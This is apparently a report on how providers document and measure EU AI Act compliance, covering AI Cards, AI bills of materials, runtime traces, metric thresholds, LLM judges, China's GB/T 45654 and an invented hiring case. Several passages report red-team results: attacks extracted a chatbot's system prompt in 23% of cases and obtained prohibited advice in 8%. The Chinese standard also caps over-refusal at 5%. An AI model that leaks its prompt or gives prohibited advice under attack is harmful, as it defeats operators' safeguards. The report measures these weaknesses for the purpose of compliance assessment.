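An answer from the bank's customer assistant is harder to reconstruct because sampling may produce a different reply to the same question. The log therefore has to contain the reply itself, along with the versions of the model and system prompt, the temperature, and the documents the assistant retrieved.

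### AI Cards

A spreadsheet could hold all of these links, but somebody would have to update it by hand, and another company's software might not be able to read it. In *AI Cards*, Golpayegani, Hupont and colleagues (2024) propose a summary sheet in nine sections, with a machine-readable version. The sections include the intended use, the main components, human involvement, the risk profile and planned changes. The machine-readable version uses a formal vocabulary of terms and the relations between them, so a program can search it for, say, risks of discrimination that no measure addresses.

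AI Cards are the best match for the risk file, since they can connect a risk to its consequences, the measures against it and the risk that remains. They link to separate descriptions of data sets and models, presumably provided by the suppliers, rather than documenting these components in detail. They have no section for cut-offs or prompts. The printed card shows which types of measure the provider applied, such as human oversight or logging. The machine-readable version can describe the measures themselves, so a builder could add P-8 and its 20% limit, but nothing in the nine sections would lead it to do so.

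Golpayegani and colleagues illustrate the card with an invented system that watches students during online exams and raises an alarm at suspicious behaviour. The risks they list include more false alarms for students who wear glasses. The alarm's threshold for suspicious behaviour is a policy setting that directly affects this risk, but they do not give it in their description of the system.

There is little evidence that the cards are useful. Twenty-three master's students rated them after a presentation and gave them an average usability score of 66 out of 100. The students were judging how easy the cards would be to use and had not maintained one for a real system.

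### AI bills of materials

A bill of materials is a manufacturer's list of the parts in a product. Software companies keep similar lists so they can quickly identify which of their products contain a flawed component. Developers have extended two widely used formats for these lists, SPDX and CycloneDX, to cover AI.

*Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) describes how more than 90 contributors added 36 fields for data sets and models to SPDX 3.0. The fields record details such as the origin of data, known biases, training settings and energy use. Rajbahadur and colleagues found that the format could represent 13 of 14 items of information that the AI Act requires. These items came from Articles 49 and 60, on registering systems and testing them in real-world conditions, and not from Annex IV on technical documentation, so the result does not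 show that a bill of materials could replace that documentation. Their mapping of medical device rules also relies partly on free-text fields, which are much harder for a program to compare than version numbers, and they concede that such fields may limit traceability and automation.

SPDX 3.0 is probably the most complete of the machine-readable forms for the data and model layers, but it covers the policy layer poorly. Its "metricDecisionThreshold" field belongs to a performance metric. If the builder measured accuracy at a cut-off of 10% and the bank later moved to 15%, the field would still correctly contain 10%. Rajbahadur and colleagues left fields for configuration and deployment to version 3.1 because this information was difficult to capture. SPDX announced a release candidate of that version in January 2026. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) lists new profiles for operations,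 services and safety, and an increase in relationship types from 59 to 76. The additional types should help with links like those in R-17, but someone still has to write down the reason for a cut-off.

*Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) extends CycloneDX for secure research settings. It identifies a model by its hash, a short code that software calculates from the whole file. Changing a single parameter changes the hash, so two companies can check that they have the same model without relying on its name. A bank could hash its settings file too, and comparing hashes would have exposed the restored rule set in April. Hashes can't be used to judge whether a model or a setting is any good.

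Filling in these lists takes work. Rajbahadur and colleagues report a trial at a large software company in which automatic collection could fill 40% of the fields for models from other suppliers. *AIGen* (Pepe, D'Amici and Bifolco, 2026) still describes practical tools as scarce. The generator it presents accepts plug-ins that collect additional information, so a bank could in principle write one that reads its own cut-offs and prompts.

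### Runtime traces

A bill of materials describes what a system contains, while a trace records what the system did on one occasion, step by step. *Traccia* (Naik, Saroj and colleagues, 2026), written by employees of the company that makes the product, describes software that builds compliance records from such traces. In its example, a loan assistant, two filters act before the application reaches the language model. One looks for attempts to manipulate the model and can block the request, and the other removes personal details such as email addresses. The trace records what triggered the first filter, how the filter responded and which policy it was applying, along with the model's identity and hashes of the input and output. People can then add reviews and incident reports, and the software labels the records with the articles of the AI Act they may relate to.

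The trace gives more direct evidence about the policy layer than the other forms do, because it can show that a particular filter ran on a particular request. Traccia also flags calls to a language model that had no filter. But a policy's identifier does not show why the bank chose that policy or who approved it, so the trace has to link to a separate policy record. An "Article 14" label on a human review also does not establish that the oversight was effective.

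Some of Traccia's settings also affect whether an investigator could rely on it. Traccia deletes raw traces on a schedule that depends on the customer's billing plan, so a bank would need a plan that keeps them for at least the six-month minimum. The software removes personal data before sending traces to the platform, which protects applicants but may remove the detail that explains a decision. A hash can reveal later tampering, but nobody can recover the payslip from it, so the bank needs to store the original securely elsewhere. Naik and colleagues give one worked example and a comparison with competitors, but they do not measure how often the software misses a filter or misclassifies one.

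### Smaller firms and trade secrets

Under the European Commission's *Article 11*, small and medium-sized companies, and since July 2026 also somewhat larger "small mid-caps", may provide the Annex IV information in a simplified manner. They must use a form that the Commission has to create, and the outside bodies that assess some systems must accept it. The form simplifies how a company presents the information, but the company still needs the underlying tests and decisions. For example, a small builder might describe R-17 in two lines on the form and would still need T-52 to support them. The *Technical documentation guideline* from AESIA, the Spanish AI supervisor, covers how to prepare and retain the documents.

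Trade secrets complicate documentation for firms of every size. Annex IV calls for the builder to explain how it used and integrated other companies' models and, where relevant, to describe the training data and labelling. For the payslip model, much of that information belongs to the supplier. Golpayegani and colleagues observe that documentation can become a joint task in which companies exchange confidential information, but they don't resolve the questions of trust and liability this raises.

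If the supplier refuses to describe its training data and the written agreement does not require it to, the builder should record the gap, the date of its request and the supplier's answer, instead of copying a phrase from the supplier's marketing. It can also test the payslip model, as it did in T-52. If it only has online access to the model, it cannot calculate a hash of the parameters and has to rely on the supplier's version number. The supplier might change the model without changing that number, but rerunning a fixed set of payslips every week would probably reveal a large change.

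### Complete files and weak safeguards

A company can fill in every field and still have poor safeguards. Naik and colleagues criticise governance products that rely on questionnaires, because the answers record which safeguards an organisation intended to have, not whether they were running. These products compete with their own, but the restored rule set at the bank shows that the problem is real. Traces solve only part of it, because a filter that runs on every message but misses 40% of what it should catch will still leave a complete record of apparently successful checks.

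Records of human review have the same weakness. Suppose a clerk confirms 300 refusals in 20 minutes. Each entry contains a name, a time and a decision, so a program that looks for missing fields finds nothing wrong. Someone has to compare the times to discover that the clerk spent an average of four seconds on each applicant.

Work pressure makes such files more likely. Rajbahadur and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners, recruited mostly through the researchers' own professional networks, who described current traceability as ad hoc and insufficient. An engineer at a start-up said that the company usually gave documentation low priority and later lost a lot of time because explanations were missing. Such a company may well write its risk file just before an assessment, when staff no longer remember why they chose a cut-off and are tempted to invent a reason.

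An auditor can guard against this by testing the links as well as reading the file. The auditor can pick some refusals at random and trace each back to its versions, as in the farm worker's case. With the bank's agreement, the auditor can also submit a farm payslip with a known income and check whether the case reaches an underwriter.

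## When does a measurement show that a legal requirement is met?

The farm payslip test in the builder's risk file produced a result of 0.75%, against a limit of 1%. The builder chose both the test and the limit. The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and "sufficiently representative" data, and people have to make several choices before a number can count as evidence on whether a system meets requirements like these.

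### From legal term to accepted result

Someone first has to decide which technical property the legal term refers to, then choose a metric, test data and a threshold. After the test, a person with the necessary authority accepts or rejects the result. The table shows these steps for two of the Act's terms, with illustrative figures for the loan system.

| Step | Accuracy | Representative data | What the Act leaves open |
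|---|---|---|---|
| Legal term | "Appropriate level of accuracy", Article 15(1) | "Sufficiently representative", Article 10(3) | What the words mean for this system |
| Technical property | Ability to tell future defaulters from sound borrowers | Resemblance between the training records and future applicants | Which property matters |
| Metric | Share of future defaulters refused | Farm workers' share of the records, divided by their share of applicants | Which metric to use |
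| Test data | 1,000 past borrowers | 20,000 training records; last year's applications | No number: how many cases, and from when |
| Threshold | At least 60% | At least 0.75 | No number: the provider chooses |
| Result | 54 of 89, or 61% | 1% divided by 4%, or 0.25 | No number: how much statistical uncertainty is tolerable |
| Acceptance | Compliance director accepts | Compliance director rejects | No number: how much remaining risk is acceptable |

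The Act does regulate how the provider makes some of these choices. The provider must set its thresholds before testing and suit them to the intended purpose. Article 8, which Eduverse reproduces, also requires compliance to take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art, so a threshold that was reasonable in 2027 may be too low by 2030. Under Article 9(5), the remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", but the article doesn't specify who decides. Presumably the provider decides first, and an authority may later disagree.

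In *MARLA*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2026) propose how regulators and companies could learn from applying the Act. They find no consensus on thresholds for accuracy, robustness, bias or explainability, and expect expert judgement to fill much of the gap. An engineer asked to assess robustness looks for a benchmark, while a lawyer thinks about obligations, and neither can easily check the other's work. *MARLA* recommends recording how each assessor chose a threshold, so that later standards can draw on those choices. This is sensible, but it doesn't help companies that have to choose a threshold before such records exist.

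### An appropriate level of accuracy

Suppose the builder tests three lending rules on 1,000 past borrowers, 89 of whom defaulted. The model and its scores are the same in each test. As before, a repaid loan earns the bank €600 and a default costs it €5,400.

| Rule | Correct decisions | Future defaulters refused | Sound borrowers refused | Bank's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse at 10% or above | 71.9% | 61% | 27% | €210,000 |
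| Refuse at 15% or above | 87.1% | 34% | 8% | €186,000 |
| Lend to everyone | 91.1% | 0% | 0% | €66,000 |

The system with the highest share of correct decisions, the most obvious metric, is one that approves every applicant. It is also the least profitable, and it makes the model pointless. The bank would prefer the first rule, but a creditworthy borrower would prefer the third because the first rejects more than a quarter of creditworthy applicants.

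Article 15 doesn't specify whose errors matter most. The Act's purpose is to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, so an authority might reasonably care more about the 27% than about the bank's profit. The builder could report several metrics, but it would then need a threshold for each and a rule for cases where one improves and another gets worse.

The result is also uncertain because the test included only 89 defaulters. The 95% confidence interval around 61% runs from about 51% to 71%. The system passes the 60% threshold if the builder compares the measured value with it, but fails if the builder wants to be confident that the true value is above 60%. Article 9(8) refers to "probabilistic thresholds" but does not specify which comparison to make. The builder should decide before it sees the result, because afterwards it will be tempted to choose whichever comparison gives a pass.

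### Sufficiently representative data

The second term looks easier to measure because the builder can count records. Farm workers make up 4% of the bank's applicants but only 1% of the training records (200 of 20,000). If the builder buys 625 farm workers' records from a rural lender, their share rises to exactly 4%. Article 10(3) allows this because a combination of data sets may meet the requirement.

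Even if farm workers make up the right share of the records, the data may include too few of them who defaulted. If 9% of farm workers default, the original 200 records contain about 18 defaults and the enlarged set about 74. A model that has to learn how farm workers' finances differ from office workers' may need several hundred defaults. The builder could add farm workers' records until it has enough, but farm workers would then make up a larger share of the data than of the bank's applicants.

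Such a data set is less representative if the word means that the data match the make-up of the population, but more representative if it means that they support reliable predictions for each group. Article 10(3) also requires appropriate statistical properties for the groups on which the provider intends the system to be used, which seems to favour the second reading. But a lawyer could defend the first, and neither reading sets a minimum number of defaults.

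The builder also has to decide which groups to count. It looked at farm workers because a payslip problem drew its attention to them. Self-employed people, recent immigrants and people over 70 might be just as scarce in the records, but a metric can only show gaps for the groups the builder included.

### Controls that a program can run

Once people have made these choices, they can write them in a form that software can execute. Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable*, propose doing this with OSCAL, a format for security checks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They add 16 properties to it for AI. A control, meaning one requirement with its check, includes a metric, a comparison operator such as "at least", a threshold and the identifier of the risk it addresses. Other properties record the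 reason for the threshold, the criterion for accepting the remaining risk, and whether the software should log a failure, issue a warning or stop the run.

Cilla Ugarte and colleagues separate data controls, which run before training and address Article 10, from model controls, which run afterwards and address Article 15. They call these checks "data policies" and "model policies", but neither belongs to the policy layer. A control can apply to a data set, a model or a system. A cut-off and a clerk's screen have no labels of their own, so the builder would have to label both "system" and explain the rest in words.

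They tried the format on a simple credit-scoring model, using a public data set of 1,000 German borrowers.

| Stage | What the control measures | Result | Threshold | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Size of the smaller outcome class relative to the larger | 0.429 | Above 0.20 | Pass |
| Data | Ratio between outcome rates for women and men | 0.818 | Above 0.80 | Pass |
| Data | Ratio between outcome rates for age groups | 0.286 | Above 0.50 | Fail |
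| Model | Accuracy | 0.795 | 0.70 | Pass |
| Model | Difference between the model's positive rates for women and men | 0.012 | Below 0.10 | Pass |

The software recorded the failure on age as an open risk with a task to fix it. The risk stayed open because the correction, which gave some records more weight in training, targeted only gender.

The gender result shows that a measurement can be reported in a precise format and still leave open whether the requirement is met. Elsewhere in the article, Cilla Ugarte and colleagues give the underlying rates as 35.16% for women and 27.68% for men, with a ratio of 0.787, which would fail. These appear to be the rates of bad credit risks, of which the data set has 300. Comparing the rates of good risks instead gives a ratio of about 0.90. The same 1,000 records can therefore produce a failure, a narrow pass or a comfortable pass. The output file was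 valid under NIST's schema, but a schema only checks that the fields have the right form.

The accuracy threshold of 0.70 has a similar problem. A program that called every borrower a good risk would score exactly 0.70, because 700 of the 1,000 borrowers are good risks. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues cite the American four-fifths rule as the source of the 0.80 threshold for gender, but they don't explain why age gets an easier threshold of 0.50.

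The second test used a downloaded model that marks 105 anatomical structures on body scans. It produced 37 rows of results broken down by patients' age and gender, but the article does not report the values. The two tests show that the software runs on different kinds of models, but not that an authority would accept the evidence. Cilla Ugarte founded the company that develops the software.

### Governance-as-Code

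In *Governance-as-Code*, Paul and Nandy (2026) focus on systems that generate text, for which a single accuracy figure is harder to define. They translate Articles 8 to 15, plus the duty to mark synthetic content, into 43 pass-or-fail criteria that are checked before release and during use. They require each threshold to be declared as a choice, with the reason recorded, so that an assessor can dispute it.

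For robustness, they calculate the threshold as

τ = max(floor, baseline − δ),

where the baseline is the pass rate that the provider claims in its technical documentation, δ is the largest drop it will tolerate, and the floor comes from a published benchmark or standard. Suppose the bank's assistant resists 95% of attacks according to its documentation, the provider tolerates a drop of 3 points and the floor is 90%. The threshold is then 92%. A provider that claims only 85% has to reach 90%, because the floor takes over.

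The formula gives a provider a reason to claim less, because a modest baseline lowers the threshold to the floor. Whether the legal requirement is met therefore depends mostly on the floor, which comes from a benchmark the provider selects. The formula does make these choices visible.

Paul and Nandy test for bias in free text by sending the same request many times, changing only a detail about the customer, such as age or income. They compare eight features of the replies, including how cautious the advice is and how many hedges and figures it contains. The criterion is not met if any feature differs significantly between groups. They accept that the test will miss biases that these features do not measure.

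The method was tested on two company systems and compared with a manual audit by lawyers and engineers. The first system was a high-risk advice chatbot that answered 12,000 queries a day. The software reproduced all eight of the audit's findings. Of 200 attacks, 23% extracted the system prompt and 8% obtained prohibited advice. On a fixed set of 500 questions, the rate of invented answers rose from 3.2% to 7.1% in six weeks. Three of the eight features of the replies depended on the customer's apparent background.

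The second system wrote marketing texts, and the software again matched the audit, with four findings. One was that the system's safety filter blocked 99.2% of openly harmful outputs but let through 34% of claims designed to be true yet misleading. Those two figures differ almost entirely because of the choice of test data.

For the chatbot, the work took 18 hours instead of 72, and people spent 14 of those 18 hours reviewing failures that the software had flagged. That is a large saving if it holds up beyond two systems. But matching an audit doesn't reveal what both methods missed, and Paul and Nandy don't report how many false alarms the reviewers had to dismiss.

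The company's staff reviewed 50 of the chatbot's 12,000 daily replies, and the software flagged this as far too few to detect a 5% deviation in quality with 95% confidence. That finding depends on the aim of the review, which is not stated. At that confidence level, 59 reviews are enough to see at least one bad reply when 5% are bad, so 50 is nearly adequate, but estimating the share of bad replies to within 5 points can take 385.

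A failed criterion is a breach only if the article it tests already applies to the system. Three of the four findings on the marketing system concern Articles 10, 11 and 15, which bind only high-risk systems, and the marketing system was not high-risk. Paul and Nandy count only the fourth, the missing marks on synthetic content, among the issues that could lead to a penalty. They also count two failures of the chatbot, on oversight and risk management, but those duties don't start until December 2027.

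### Language models as judges

Deciding whether a reply manipulates the customer is harder for a program than counting the directives in it, so some developers give that task to another language model. *Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) presents govllm, free software that uses language models to score a system's replies while the system is in use, on criteria such as privacy, transparency and human oversight.

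The operator gives each criterion a weight, and govllm adds up the weighted scores. With equal weights, a reply that scores 1.0 for transparency and 0.4 for privacy gets 0.7 overall. A high transparency score doesn't excuse a privacy violation, so the operator can also set a minimum for each criterion and exclude any model that falls below one. When the judges disagree strongly, the software is meant to pass the case to a person instead of averaging their scores.

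Dussert tested four small models as judges on 49 cases. Each case had a prompt, a reply and the expected answers to four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the reply acknowledges its limitations. Averaged over three question orders, agreement with the expected answers ranged from 51.5% for the worst judge to 69.1% for the best, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The worst judge, a version of Mistral, was also among the most coherent, with reasons that supported its scores 92.7% of the time. A compliance officer who read only its explanations would probably have trusted it. Question order strongly affected some of the other judges. The best judge matched 77.5% of the expected answers on privacy with the questions in one order and 52.5% in another, although the replies were the same.

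A panel that assigned each criterion to the judge that was best at it scored 72.6%. Dussert takes this as support for specialised judges, but the evidence is weak. The panel was scored on the same 49 cases used to choose its specialists, which tends to inflate its score. Dussert estimates an uncertainty of at least 15 points either way for a single criterion, and the panel beat the best single judge by 3.5 points. The expected answers come from regulators' published decisions and guidance, but legal experts have not yet validated them.

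Much larger models might do better than these four, which all run on a laptop. Even so, a company that uses a language model as a judge must also test that model's accuracy on cases that people have already decided.

### China's numerical tests

China has put numbers into a national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), GB/T 45654-2025. The standard took effect on 1 November 2025 and covers services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public. It builds on an earlier technical document, TC260-003, translated in AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The standard would cover the bank's customer assistant if the bank offered it to the public in China, but it would not cover the loan formula.

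Assigning the table's main figures to layers is an interpretation, although the standard has its own division into training data, models and safety measures.

| Layer | Test | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Sample each source before and after collecting from it | Reject a source if more than 5% is illegal or "unhealthy" |
| Data | People check at least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
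| Data | Software checks at least 10% of the items of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
| Model | People check the answers to at least 1,000 test questions, and software checks at least 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable in each check |
| Model | Ask at least 300 questions that the model should refuse | At least 95% refused |
| Model | Ask at least 300 questions that the model should answer | At most 5% refused |
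| Interface | Count the clicks needed to stop the service from training on a user's input | No more than 4, given as an example |

The 90% requirement applies to the model's output before any other processing, so a provider can't meet it by adding a filter afterwards. This avoids confusing a model with a package that contains one.

The 5% and 90% limits are in the standard's main requirements, while the sample sizes and the other percentages for data and refusals are in an appendix "for reference". The Standardization Administration of China classes the whole standard as recommended, not compulsory. But the standard is meant to support the procedure by which providers file their services with the authorities, so providers have good reason to follow it. Its American translators think it is unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter measures in such a competitive industry.

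These numbers make it much easier to see when a provider has failed, but someone still has to judge which outputs are acceptable. An output fails if it contains any of 31 listed risks, from age discrimination and breach of privacy to harming the national image. Two reviewers could disagree about whether a joke harms the national image, and the 90% figure depends on how they classify it.

The provider also writes its own bank of at least 2,000 test questions, following rules on how many must address each risk. Easy questions produce a high score. Even with fair questions, the score depends partly on chance. A model that gives acceptable answers 89% of the time has about a one in six chance of reaching 90% on a sample of 1,000.

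The EU could hardly copy this approach for all high-risk systems. China's standard covers one family of services and mostly one kind of failure, harmful content. The AI Act's term "appropriate" has to cover credit scores, lifts and medical scans, and an error rate that is excellent for one of these could be disastrous for another.

### European standards and the presumption of conformity

The EU leaves much of the detail to harmonised standards, which the European Commission asks the standards bodies to write and then reviews. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission cites a standard in the Official Journal if the standard accurately reflects the Act's provisions, and this gives the standard a presumption of conformity. An authority must then presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the requirements it covers, but can still show otherwise. A provider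 may ignore the standard, but then has to demonstrate compliance in some other way.

Only one of the standards below has reached that point.

| Standard | Subject | Main article | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | 17 | Cited in October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | Draft sent out for enquiry in May 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 | Draft at the enquiry stage |
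| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | 15 | Working draft in early 2026 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | 10 | Working draft in early 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of data sets | 10 | Working draft in early 2026 |

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard in July. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the Commission's citation to 14 October. The entries for risk management and cybersecurity come from the drafts themselves, and the cybersecurity draft is CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*. Nannini and colleagues described the last three standards as working drafts in April, and all three were still in development in October.

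The cited standard covers how a provider organises its work. If the builder follows it, an authority will presume that the builder has proper procedures for testing and data management, but not that the loan system is accurate or its data representative.

The other standards may not set numerical thresholds either. Like the draft on risk management, standards meant for every kind of high-risk system will probably let the provider set the thresholds, while prescribing how to choose a metric and justify a threshold. That would still help the builder, because an authority could dispute the builder's reasons but would find it harder to dispute the prescribed method.

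The Commission moved the deadline for the standards from April 2025 to August 2026, according to a timeline from the Council of the European Union. To save time, the standards bodies decided to skip the final formal vote on delayed drafts that do well at the enquiry stage. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that, under this procedure, comments from the enquiry go into the next version. If an expert points out a serious flaw in the bias draft, the standards bodies could publish the text first and correct it later. The Commission's review would then be the main protection against giving that text a presumption of conformity.

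### Fairness, rights and thresholds

Some critics object to the whole chain where fundamental rights are concerned. A bias threshold determines how much unequal treatment a company may tolerate, and an engineer may set it in a configuration file without realising this. Teichmann points out in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* that the Act contains no numerical thresholds for harms such as discrimination or loss of privacy, and argues that balancing AI's benefits against risks to rights takes political and ethical judgement as well as technical analysis.

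Teichmann suggests borrowing the principle from safety regulation that a company must reduce a risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The person who accepts the remaining risk would then have to decide whether that point has been reached. However, Article 9(5) requires providers to reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible" and doesn't mention cost, so it could be read as stricter than this principle. The principle is also easier to apply to a broken arm than to an unjust refusal, because there is no agreed way to price the refusal.

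Rights also belong to individuals, but most metrics describe groups, so statistics alone may not settle whether a decision was lawful. Suppose the bank lends to 70% of the men and 69% of the women who apply, a gap that almost any threshold would allow. If an underwriter turned down one of the women because she was pregnant, she has a strong claim, and the small gap is no defence. Conversely, a gap of 15 points may be lawful if the bank can show that the rule behind it serves a legitimate aim and is proportionate.

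Choosing among fairness metrics is also hard, because a system that satisfies one may fail another. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues cite research which found that a system can satisfy supposedly incompatible metrics in practice if each is allowed some slack. A person, rather than a program, then has to decide how much slack to allow each metric.

These are good arguments against treating a threshold as the legal test, but much weaker ones against measuring at all. Road traffic law uses measured speed both as the legal test and as evidence. Where the limit is 50 km/h, the measured speed decides whether a driver broke it. In a careless driving case, it is only evidence. Driving at 45 km/h may be careless in thick fog, so the court also considers the weather, the road and what the driver could see.

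Courts can treat figures about AI as evidence without making a fixed percentage the legal test. They did so in the SCHUFA case, where the figure was how often lenders refused people with low scores. Without that evidence, the applicant would have had little to support her argument about how lenders used the score.

For the loan system, a large gap between groups should lead the bank and the builder to investigate, even if it is within the threshold. A small gap justifies some confidence, but they still have to deal with individual complaints and with groups they did not measure. Paul and Nandy similarly name misplaced confidence as the main risk of their own software, since a pass covers only the criteria that someone encoded.

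The person who accepts the result therefore needs to know more than whether the system passed. In the builder's case, the compliance director should know which metrics the engineers rejected, how uncertain the result is and who would bear the remaining errors. She also needs the power to refuse a system that has passed every threshold, for instance because most of the 27% of sound borrowers it turns away have no other bank to go to.

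## How does the method work on a hiring system?

This case and its numbers are invented. A vendor sells a system that helps employers decide whom to interview. Its model scores each job applicant from 0 to 100, and its screen lists the applicants for recruiters. A private company buys the system in early 2028, when the high-risk duties already apply, so the vendor is the provider and the company is the deployer. The vendor's instructions allow a cut-off score from 55 to 75, and the company chooses the value.

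The employer receives 1,000 applications, 600 from people in group A and 400 from people in group B. The groups could be men and women, or two ethnic groups.

### Classifying the system

Point 4(a) of Annex III covers systems for recruiting or selecting people, including those that filter applications or evaluate candidates. The European Commission's draft guidelines give an almost identical example, a tool that compares CVs with job descriptions and produces scores and rankings such as "top 5 candidates". The draft classifies the tool as high-risk even though recruiters may override it, because its rankings are a primary input to their decision.

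The vendor could try to claim the exemption for narrow procedural tasks. The Commission's draft guidelines allow it for software that schedules interviews or puts CVs into a searchable database, but say that scoring or ranking applicants is likely to go beyond such a task. Even without that guidance, the vendor's system couldn't use the exemption because it profiles applicants. The examples in the draft could still change. Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, reports that the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and plans to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

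### Assigning duties, owners, records and metrics

The assignment to layers is an interpretation, and the metrics are choices that the Act does not prescribe.

| Layer | Duty | Owner | Record | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Use representative training data and look for bias (Article 10) | Vendor | Description of the past applications used for training | B's share of the training records, divided by its share of applicants |
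| Model | Achieve and declare appropriate accuracy (Article 15) | Vendor | Test report for the model version | How well scores predict later job performance in each group |
| Policy | Control foreseeable risks (Article 9); follow the instructions (Article 26(1)) | Vendor for the permitted range; employer for the value | Cut-off, reason, approver and dates | Ratio between the groups' pass rates |
| Interface | Make the output interpretable and oversight possible (Articles 13 and 14); assign competent recruiters (Article 26(2)) | Vendor for the screen; employer for its use | Image of the screen; log of the applications recruiters opened | Ratio between the groups' interview rates |
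| Whole system | Monitor the system in use (Articles 72 and 26(5)) | Both | Risk file | Ratio between the groups' job-offer rates |

Employers have one duty that the bank did not have towards its borrowers. Under Article 26(7), as reproduced by the European Commission, an employer must inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before it uses a high-risk system at the workplace. Outside applicants are not workers, so they get notice under Article 26(11) instead. Both rules probably cover existing staff who apply for the job.

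Unlike the bank, an ordinary private employer does not have to assess the impact on fundamental rights under Article 27. For that assessment, the employer would have had to describe its hiring process, including how many people its recruiters interview and in what order. A data protection impact assessment under the GDPR may fill this gap, and Article 26(9) requires the employer to use the vendor's instructions when preparing one.

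### Moving the cut-off

The employer first sets the cut-off at 70, then tries 60 on the same applications.

| Cut-off | Group A passes | Group B passes | B's rate divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 180 of 600 (30%) | 84 of 400 (21%) | 0.70 |
| 60 | 270 of 600 (45%) | 164 of 400 (41%) | 0.91 |

A group's selection rate is the share of its members who get through, and the last column is the ratio between the two groups' rates. A ratio of 1 means that both groups get through equally often. Under the four-fifths rule, an American convention, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign, so the cut-off of 70 needs a closer look and the cut-off of 60 does not.

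Every applicant has the same score in both runs, so the model and its accuracy are unchanged. The vendor's test report on the model would also be the same. The ratio changed because the employer changed a setting in the policy layer, and an auditor who examined only the training data and the model would have missed that change.

Part of the improvement is just arithmetic, though. With a cut-off of 0, everybody passes and the ratio is 1, however biased the scores are. A lower cut-off leaves more of the selection to a later stage, so the employer has to measure that stage as well.

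### Interviewing from the top of the list

The employer keeps the cut-off at 60, which leaves 434 people, but the recruiters have time for only 100 interviews. The screen sorts applicants by score, highest first, and the recruiters interview the first 100. Of these, 80 are from group A and 20 from group B, or 13.3% and 5% of each group's applicants. The ratio of these rates is 0.375, much lower than the 0.70 that made the employer reconsider its cut-off.

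| Place in the list | Group A | Group B | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| 101 to 264 (the rest who scored 70 or above) | 100 | 64 | 39% |
| 265 to 434 (scored from 60 to just under 70) | 90 | 80 | 47% |
| Below the cut-off | 330 | 236 | 42% |

Lowering the cut-off from 70 let in another 170 people, but they all ranked below 264th place, so the recruiters interviewed the same 100 people they would have interviewed anyway. Sorting by score and stopping at 100 was in effect a second, stricter cut-off that nobody had written down.

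The ratio for the whole process is the ratio at the cut-off multiplied by the ratio at the next stage. Of those who passed at 60, the recruiters interviewed 80 of 270 from group A (29.6%) and 20 of 164 from group B (12.2%), a ratio of 0.412. With the cut-off at 70, the corresponding ratio would have been 0.536:

cut-off 70: 0.700 × 0.536 = 0.375

cut-off 60: 0.911 × 0.412 = 0.375

Changing the cut-off moved the disparity to the next stage. If the employer had reported only the pass rates, its figures would have improved even though the same people got interviews.

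### Finding the layer and its owner

The sort order is hard to assign to a layer. The rule that produces a ranking is strictly a policy setting, like the rule behind AlienChat's list of popular characters. But the settings file would contain only a cut-off of 60 and an instruction to sort by score, and neither excludes anyone who passed. The exclusion happens when recruiters with limited time work through a screen that shows applicants in that order. It therefore seems better to record the problem under the interface layer, with a link to the sort setting.

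Group B is scarce among the top 100 because of how the model scores people, not because of the sorting. The model may have learned to score this way from past recruiters who favoured group A. The vendor needs to find out what distinguishes the top 100 from the next 164, which could take months, whereas changing the order of the list takes minutes.

Article 9(3), in the amended text from Osborne Clarke, limits the provider's risk management to risks that it can reasonably reduce through the system's design or through technical information. The vendor can reduce this risk in both ways, even if it never told anyone to stop at 100. It chose the default order, and it could warn employers that the cut-off has little effect when far more people pass than they can interview. Article 9 also requires the vendor to consider the context in which employers will presumably use the system, and it can easily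 foresee that busy recruiters will start at the top of a list.

The employer can't leave everything to the vendor either, because it decided how many people to interview and must monitor the system and pass on relevant information. If the vendor concludes that the default order makes its system non-compliant, Article 20 requires the vendor to correct the fault and inform its other customers, who may unknowingly have the same problem.

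This works only if the employer knows which applicants belong to group B. If the groups are ethnic, Article 4a allows the employer to process that information but doesn't require it. One condition in *Digital Omnibus on AI* is that no other party may receive or access the data. The employer therefore couldn't send the vendor a list of applicants with their ethnicity, but it could send the totals in the tables above, which identify nobody. An employer that never collects the information would see only a log of 100 properly conducted interviews.

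### The risk-file entry and the remedy

The employer reports its totals, and the vendor opens an entry in its risk file. The employer would be wise to keep a copy.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | H-4 |
| Risk | Recruiters interview only the top of a sorted list, so few people from group B get an interview |
| Layer | Interface, linked to the sort setting; possible cause in the data or model under investigation |
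| Owners | Employer's head of recruitment, for the interviews; vendor's product manager, for the default order and the warning |
| Evidence | 434 passed; interview rates 13.3% and 5%; ratio 0.375 |
| Versions | Model 2.1; cut-off 60; screen 5 |
| Measure | Choose the 100 interviewees at random from everyone who passes |
| Test | Ratio between interview rates over the next several hiring rounds, against a limit of 0.80 set in advance |
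| Remaining-risk decision | Open until the vendor reports whether higher scores above 60 predict better work |

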